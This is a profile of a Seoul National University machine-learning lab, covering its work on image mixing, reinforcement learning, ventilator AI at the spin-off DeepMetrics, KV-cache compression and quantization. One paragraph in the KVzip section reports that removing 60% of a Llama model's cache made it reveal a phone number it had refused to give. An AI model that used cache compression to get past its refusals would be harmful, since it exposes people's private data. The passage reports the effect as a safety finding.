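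The penalty applies only to overlap above the threshold τ. Kim and colleagues added the threshold because without it the penalty reduced overlap so strongly that many of the new images consisted of a single old image.

The method handles images in groups of 20. If each cell comes from one image, there are 20³²⁰ possible choices for a group, or about 10⁴¹⁶. The overlap term also has increasing returns, the opposite of the submodular property, which makes the full problem hard. The algorithm therefore works on one new image at a time and keeps the others fixed. It replaces the overlap term with a simple penalty for each source, which is higher for sources that the other new images already use a lot. The resulting problem is submodular, so a standard algorithm can handle it. The method goes through the group this way several times and reaches a good solution, though not necessarily the best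 one.

The table shows the percentage of test examples that the trained networks got wrong. The last row uses recordings of spoken commands.

| Data | No mixing | Mixup | CutMix | Puzzle Mix | Co-Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 23.59 | 22.43 | 21.29 | 20.62 | 19.87 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 43.40 | 43.48 | 43.11 | 36.52 | 35.85 |
| ImageNet | 24.03 | 22.97 | 22.92 | 22.49 | 22.39 |
| Spoken commands | 4.84 | 3.91 | 3.76 | 3.70 | 3.54 |

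Co-Mixup has the lowest error in every row, but its lead over Puzzle Mix, the lab's earlier method, is small. On ImageNet the difference is 0.1 percentage points, or about 50 of the 50,000 validation images. Puzzle Mix had already achieved most of the improvement on Tiny-ImageNet.

The difference in calibration is more impressive. When a well-calibrated network reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.9 percentage points without mixing. The older methods widened it to 17.7 points for mixup and 7.5 for Puzzle Mix, because their networks' confidence was too low. Co-Mixup reduced the gap to 1.9 points.

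In another experiment, mixing more images at random didn't help. Ordinary mixup's error on CIFAR-100 rose from 22.43% to 23.12% when it combined four images instead of two. So the careful selection seems to matter, at least on that dataset.

According to Song, the paper was one of 53 selected for oral presentation at the ICLR conference, out of 2,997 submissions. The lab later used discrete optimization to make networks smaller, with a 2022 paper on choosing which channels to keep and a 2023 paper on reducing the number of layers.

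### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The lab's first paper on the subject, *EMI* (2018), is about exploration, or what an agent should try when it doesn't yet know where the rewards are. Song wrote it with Sergey Levine, a prominent robotics and reinforcement learning researcher at Berkeley, and others. They presented it at the ICML conference in 2019.

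Later papers dealt with agents that cope with new situations, discover achievements that build on one another, or learn from people's preferences. A 2021 paper was about offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from existing records. This is useful where trial and error would be dangerous, such as in intensive care units, where Song's company hopes to use reinforcement learning.

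### DeepMetrics

Song founded the company, DeepMetrics, in 2020 with doctors from Seoul National University Hospital. In a job notice that September, DeepMetrics (2020) described itself as a joint spin-off of Song's lab and two professors at the hospital, Lee Hyung-chul and Ko Young-il. Lee was responsible for AI in the hospital's information office. The company said it would soon receive seed funding at a valuation of nearly 10 billion won.

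The seed round came to 1.5 billion won, about $1.1 million. Kang reported in July 2021, in *Kakao Ventures Makes Seed Investment in Medical AI Company 'DeepMetrix'*, that Kakao Ventures had invested together with Shinhan Capital and IMM Investment. The company also received about the same amount in government research funding.

At that point DeepMetrics worked mainly on biosignals, the measurements that monitors take from a patient's body. According to Kang, the company had software that estimated blood pressure in the arteries from photoplethysmography, an optical measurement of blood flow that a fingertip clip can make. Other programs classified heart valve disease and rated the severity of irregular heartbeats. The article mentions ventilators only in passing, as one of two areas for which the company was still developing AI models. A recruiting poster from DeepMetrics (2022) doesn't mention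 ventilators and gives the company's field as "health care and design optimization".

By February 2023, ventilator control had become the main product. In another job notice, DeepMetrics (2023) said it was developing AI to control ventilators automatically, using combinatorial optimization and reinforcement learning. The goal was to match a hospital lung specialist. It planned to license the software to international ventilator manufacturers, who would build it into their machines. The company also said Song wrote code himself, checked raw data by hand and had introduced compulsory code reviews modelled on Google's.

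This is much harder to prove than an estimate of blood pressure, which researchers can compare with a direct measurement. For a ventilator, they first have to establish what the right setting would have been. A notice that Cha (2025) posted for the company in September 2025 shows how it was approaching the problem. DeepMetrics and the hospital were running an exploratory clinical trial on the best ventilator settings, and the company needed a student to build a web tool for it. Doctors would use the tool to view a patient's electronic record and enter the settings they considered best.

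Two months later, Han (2025) wrote in a job notice that the company aimed to automate intensive care devices in general, including drug pumps and machines that do the work of the kidneys. DeepMetrics had built its own detailed dataset of about 10,000 intensive care patients, according to the notice. The person hired would design clinical studies, set a reference standard for correct answers and publish the results in medical journals. DeepMetrics does not appear to have published any results from the ventilator trial, so there is no public evidence yet that its software chooses settings as well as a specialist or helps patients recover.

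In August 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *Mek ICS Secures Exclusive Rights to Seoul National University Hospital's "Hypoxemia Prediction AI" Technology* reported that DeepMetrics had signed a business agreement with Mek ICS, a South Korean maker of ventilators and patient monitors, to develop technology for operating ventilators optimally. The article gives no terms and doesn't mention a finished product. The exclusive licence in its headline is a separate deal between Mek ICS and the hospital, for software that predicts when a patient's blood oxygen is about to fall.

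## The lab from 2024 to 2026: efficient language models, students and present role

By 2023 the lab had several years of experience making image networks smaller and faster. It then applied the same skills to large language models, which need more memory with every word they process.

### Why long conversations fill memory

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates one token at a time. It chooses each new token using the earlier ones, through an operation called attention. Every token has a key and a value, both lists of numbers. The model compares the newest token's query, a third list, with all the earlier keys. The better a key matches, the more its token's value counts in the result.

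The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the model stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the KV cache. A model repeats the operation in many layers, and each layer has several "heads" that work side by side, so a token leaves many keys and values behind. Jégou and Jeblick (2026), in *KVzap*, describe the shape of the cache, which gives its size:

size = 2 × layers × heads × tokens × numbers per key × bytes per number.

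The 2 is there because each key comes with a value. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, 8 heads that store keys and values, and 128 numbers per key. At two bytes per number, each token takes up 131,072 bytes, and a text of 124,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, takes up 16.3 GB. The model's 8 billion weights need about 16 GB at the same precision. A server needs only one copy of the weights for all its users, but every conversation needs its own cache.

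### Compressed Context Memory

The lab's first approach was to train the model to compress its own cache. *Compressed Context Memory For Online Language Model Interaction* (Kim, Yeom and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICLR 2024) adds a compression token after each new piece of a conversation. This token attends to the new text and the existing memory. The system then keeps the token's keys and values and discards those of the text.

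One version of the method appends each new record to the memory, which still grows, but slowly. The other averages all the records into a memory of fixed size.

With ordinary training, the model got better at answering the training questions without any context, so using the memory did little to improve its answers. Its loss without context fell from 2.69 to 1.84 on the training data but stayed at 2.59 on the test data. The researchers therefore froze the model's original weights and trained a small set of extra weights that act only on the compression tokens.

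They tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on tasks it had to learn from examples in its context. The table shows the results after 16 rounds of examples.

| | Full context | Appended records | Averaged records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stored context | 800 | 128 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 70.8% | 70.0% | 69.6% |
| Answers per second on an 80 GB processor | 5.3 | 24.4 | 69.9 |

The averaged version loses 1.2 points of accuracy but answers 13 times as fast. With smaller memories, the processor can handle up to 950 requests at once instead of 60. However, 800 tokens is a short context, and anyone using the method on another model has to train the extra weights first.

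### KVzip

KVzip deletes the less useful parts of the existing cache instead of writing a summary. It needs no training and works on texts of up to 170,000 tokens. It is the lab's most prominent recent work and, according to Song, was one of 77 oral presentations chosen from 21,575 submissions to the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

The method suits a company that loads a long manual into a model once and then answers many questions about it. Earlier methods, such as SnapKV, keep only the parts of the cache that help answer the first question, so they may discard something a later question needs. Reprocessing the full manual for every question avoids this but takes a lot of computation.

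Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *KVzip*, chose a test that doesn't depend on any question. If the model could still repeat the whole text from what remains in the cache, nothing important should be missing. After the model has read the text, the method feeds it the instruction "Repeat the previous context:", followed by the text itself. The model doesn't have to write anything. The method only records how much attention each key-value pair in the cache receives along the way:

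score of a pair = the highest attention it receives from any token of the repeated text.

It then deletes the pairs with the lowest scores across all heads and layers.

Scoring each pair by the highest attention it receives protects details the model uses only once, such as a digit of a phone number. Suppose the model repeats three tokens, and one pair receives attention of 0, 0 and 0.30, while another receives 0.15 each time. The second pair receives more attention in total, but the first has the higher score.

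The table of attention values for a whole novel would be enormous, so the method repeats the text in chunks of about 2,000 tokens and scores each chunk's pairs separately.

A cache that is good for repetition might not be good for answering questions, so the researchers compared the attention that pairs receive in different tasks. Pairs that received strong attention during question answering, summarization or mathematical reasoning mostly received it during repetition too, but two different questions about the same text drew on quite different pairs. This is good evidence for choosing repetition, although it comes from a few examples, and the benchmark results matter more.

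On 12 benchmarks, KVzip typically reduced the cache to between a quarter and a third of its size with little loss of accuracy, and made attention about twice as fast during answering. It could remove 90% of the cache for highly repetitive texts, but accuracy on one retrieval task fell even at 70%. Combined with storing the cache at 4 bits per number, KVzip cut the 16.3 GB cache in the Llama example to 1.2 GB. SnapKV and other rivals often lost accuracy after removing just 10%, but they were designed to compress the cache for a known question, and in this test they had to compress it without one.

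The researchers also found that compression could make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. They gave a Llama model a text containing a person's phone number and asked for the number. With the full cache, the model replied that it couldn't provide personal contact information. With 60% of the cache removed, it gave the number. The compressed cache kept what the model needed to repeat the text but had apparently lost something that led it to refuse. This is a single example, and Kim and colleagues expect limited practical consequences, but it shows that accuracy benchmarks can miss changes in behaviour.

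### Outside tests of KVzip

KVzip's main drawback is the time it takes to process the text a second time. *EchoPress* (Lin, Geng and Bourgeat, 2026) measured this on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with 128,000 tokens. Reading the text took about 35 seconds, and KVzip added another 77. A company that asks hundreds of questions about one manual can accept the delay, but it is probably too long for someone who has one question about a document.

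Jégou and Jeblick of NVIDIA ranked KVzip first for accuracy among the methods in their benchmark but judged it too slow for live use. They also pointed out that it can't compress text while the model is still writing. This rules it out for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. They wrote that, as of January 2026, the major programs for running language models had not adopted any method of this kind.

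KVzip reduced accuracy only slightly in outside tests. In published results that Lin and colleagues cite, Qwen3-8B scored 92.2% on RULER, a set of long-text tasks, after KVzip removed seven eighths of its cache. Jégou and Jeblick measured 95.3% with the full cache.

KVzip is not always the best method. *EVICPRESS* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on a varied collection of texts, keeping 60% of the cache. KVzip did the least damage on 40.3% of the texts, a much simpler method on 40.0%, and SnapKV on the rest. *KVDiagnosis* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2027), a benchmark released in August 2026 for a 2027 conference, includes KVzip among the 25 methods it surveys but not among the eight it tests.

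Several groups have tried to get KVzip's scores without the second reading. Jang-Hyun Kim, KVzip's lead author, worked on one such method without Song at NAVER AI Lab, part of the South Korean internet company. That method, *Fast KVzip* (Kim, Han and Yun, 2026), runs the repetition test in advance on ordinary web text and trains small add-ons to predict the scores. NVIDIA's KVzap takes a similar approach. EchoPress repeats only the first chunk and estimates the rest from calculations the model has already made. *KV²* (Wesch, Liu and Niehues, 2026) picks out the informative tokens with a test that takes little compute, then reprocesses only those.

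Lin and colleagues timed four of the methods on the same 128,000 tokens, though not all with the same software.

| Method | Needs training for each model | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| KVzip | No | 77.0 seconds |
| EchoPress | No | 3.9 seconds |
| Fast KVzip | Yes | 1.1 seconds |
| KVzap | Yes | 0.3 seconds |

EchoPress was about as accurate as KVzip in most of the reported tests. KVzip's original procedure therefore already looks outdated for live use, but the faster methods still try to match its scoring.

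### Fewer bits per weight

The lab has also worked on quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Models usually use 16 bits per weight. With 2 bits, the weights take up an eighth of the space, but a simple scheme can then represent only four values, and the rounding errors can ruin the model.

Most methods go through the model layer by layer and choose rounded weights that keep each layer's outputs close to the originals. They treat all outputs as equally important. Kim, El Halabi and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedQuant*, weight each error by its effect on the model's final loss. In symbols, they minimize

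the sum of (g × (z − ẑ))² over all outputs,

where z is the original output, ẑ is the output after rounding, and g is the gradient, which measures how strongly the final loss reacts to that output. Suppose one output is off by 0.1 and another by 0.3. The usual method counts these errors as 0.01 and 0.09 and works mainly on the second. If the gradients are 10 and 1, the errors count as 1 and 0.09, so the first becomes the priority.

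An earlier method, SqueezeLLM, also used gradients but treated each weight separately, so it did not account for the way rounding one weight up can cancel out the error from rounding another down. Tests on Llama 2 7B at about 2 bits show the benefit of combining gradients with cancellation. They measure perplexity, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the actual words of a test text. The original model scores 5.12 and SqueezeLLM 39.58. A new algorithm from the lab that accounts for cancellation but does not use gradients scores 23.31, and adding GuidedQuant lowers this to 8.83. The benefit is smaller for QTIP, a more elaborate method that encodes weights in groups, where GuidedQuant lowers perplexity from 6.82 to 6.11.

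GuidedQuant improves the rounding at a given number of bits. Lee and Song (2025), in *Q-Palette*, ask how to divide a fixed budget of bits among the layers, since some layers tolerate rounding better than others. In theory, each extra bit can cut the squared error to a quarter. The best division is then

bits for a layer = C + ½ log₂(a / n),

where a is the layer's sensitivity to errors, n is its number of weights, and C is a constant that makes the total fit the budget. (The full solution also sets a minimum number of bits.) Take two layers of equal size, one four times as sensitive as the other, with an average of 3 bits. The formula gives them 3.5 and 2.5 bits, and the total weighted error is 20% lower than with 3 bits each.

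The best number of bits is often fractional, but the most accurate existing tools offered only whole numbers. Lee and Song built a collection of quantizers whose bit counts increase in steps as small as a quarter of a bit. To get 2.75 bits, for example, they store half of a layer at 2.5 bits and the other half at 3.

Choosing one quantizer per layer within a budget is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items under a weight limit. A standard solver can solve this. The lab's version also decides which neighbouring layers to merge into a single calculation to save time.

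On a consumer graphics card, the resulting version of Llama 3.1 8B ran 36% faster than one compressed with NormalFloat, a common 4-bit-style format, and had lower perplexity. Using a single 3.25-bit quantizer for all layers gave a 17% speedup. Allocating different numbers of bits to different layers raised it to 28%, and merging layers raised it to 36%.

### Games and chip design

Two papers at the ICML conference in 2026 deal with other subjects. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) returns to reinforcement learning. A world model predicts the next frame of a game from the current frame and the player's action, so an agent can practise on predicted games instead of real ones. Over long sequences, objects in these predictions tend to appear twice, vanish or turn into something else.

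The paper attributes the problem to generating every patch of the new frame from scratch. For each patch, its method either copies one from the previous frame or generates a new one. It can use each old patch only once, which helps prevent doubling, and it looks for the assignment that best fits the model's predictions. The method requires no changes to the world model.

On Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game, agents trained this way earned 72.5% of the maximum reward, up from a previous best of 67.4%. The earlier method reached 68.6% when the researchers reran it with their own settings, so the improvement is closer to four points. Human experts earn 65.0%, but they still lead the agents on the benchmark's other measure, 50.5% to 35.6%.

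The second paper, *Rule2DRC* (2026), presents a benchmark that tests language model agents on a chip design task. Factories give designers layout rules, such as the minimum distance between two wires, and engineers turn these rules into scripts that check a layout automatically. The benchmark has 1,000 rules in ordinary language. An agent writes a script for each rule, and the benchmark runs the scripts on a total of 13,921 layouts to check whether they find the violations. This is a stricter test than comparing a script's text with a model answer, because two very different scripts can both be correct.

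### Students and partners

The lab has eight graduate students, according to SNU MLLAB's *People* page: Seungyong Moon, Gaon An, Deokjae Lee, Jinuk Kim, Wun Hur, Youngin Kim, Junyoung Yeom and Sihun Chu. Six students have graduated.

| Graduate | Degree | Work in the lab includes | Next position listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang-Hyun Kim | PhD, 2025 | Co-Mixup, KVzip | Apple, New York |
| Yeonwoo Jeong | PhD, 2024 | Efficient embeddings | Ludo Robotics |
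| Jaekyeom Kim | PhD, 2023 | EMI | LG AI Research, Michigan |
| Junhyeok Lee | Master's, 2025 | Learning from preferences | None |
| Wonho Choo | Master's, 2022 | Puzzle Mix, Co-Mixup | Kakao |
| Hyoungseok Kim | Master's, 2020 | EMI | Nvidia |

Jinuk Kim, the first author of GuidedQuant, did part of that work as an intern at Google. In April 2026 SNU MLLAB announced that Apple had selected him for its fellowship for PhD students in AI and machine learning.

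The lab names Google, NAVER AI Lab, Samsung and the game company Krafton as current partners. Sangdoo Yun of NAVER co-wrote Compressed Context Memory and KVzip. Researchers from Google and from Samsung's AI lab in Montreal worked on GuidedQuant, and Bumsoo Park of Krafton worked on the world model paper. Samsung Electronics also helped fund KVzip and Q-Palette, the latter partly through its mobile phone division. Samsung has a commercial interest in this work because phones have little memory. The South Korean government and the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research also funded KVzip.

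Song has also written two papers with Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning researcher at New York University. The first, from 2024, describes how to train a neural network to greedily choose batches of candidates to test in problems such as protein design, where each test is expensive. The second, from 2025, is about finding the causes of a chosen variable in large systems by learning from simulated data.

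An April 2024 copy of Song's homepage lists a New York address. It still describes him as an associate professor in Seoul and doesn't mention a visiting post, so the reason for the address is unclear.

### Present role

Song is still an associate professor in Seoul. In 2024 he described his interests as machine learning, combinatorial optimization and algorithms. On his latest homepage he describes a much narrower focus on the efficiency of large language models and the infrastructure for running them, with combinatorial optimization and algorithms as the foundation.

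Song served as an area chair, overseeing the review of a group of submissions, at NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023 and at ICML in 2023 and 2024. In 2022 he gave an invited talk on learning with combinatorial structures at the Samsung AI Forum.

According to the research statement on its *About Us* page, SNU MLLAB aims to develop optimization algorithms that are theoretically sound and useful in practice. Its stated research questions are how such methods can keep up with growing computational demands and how learning systems can stay reliable in unpredictable environments. Song does not appear to have made any public statement on AI risk or regulation.
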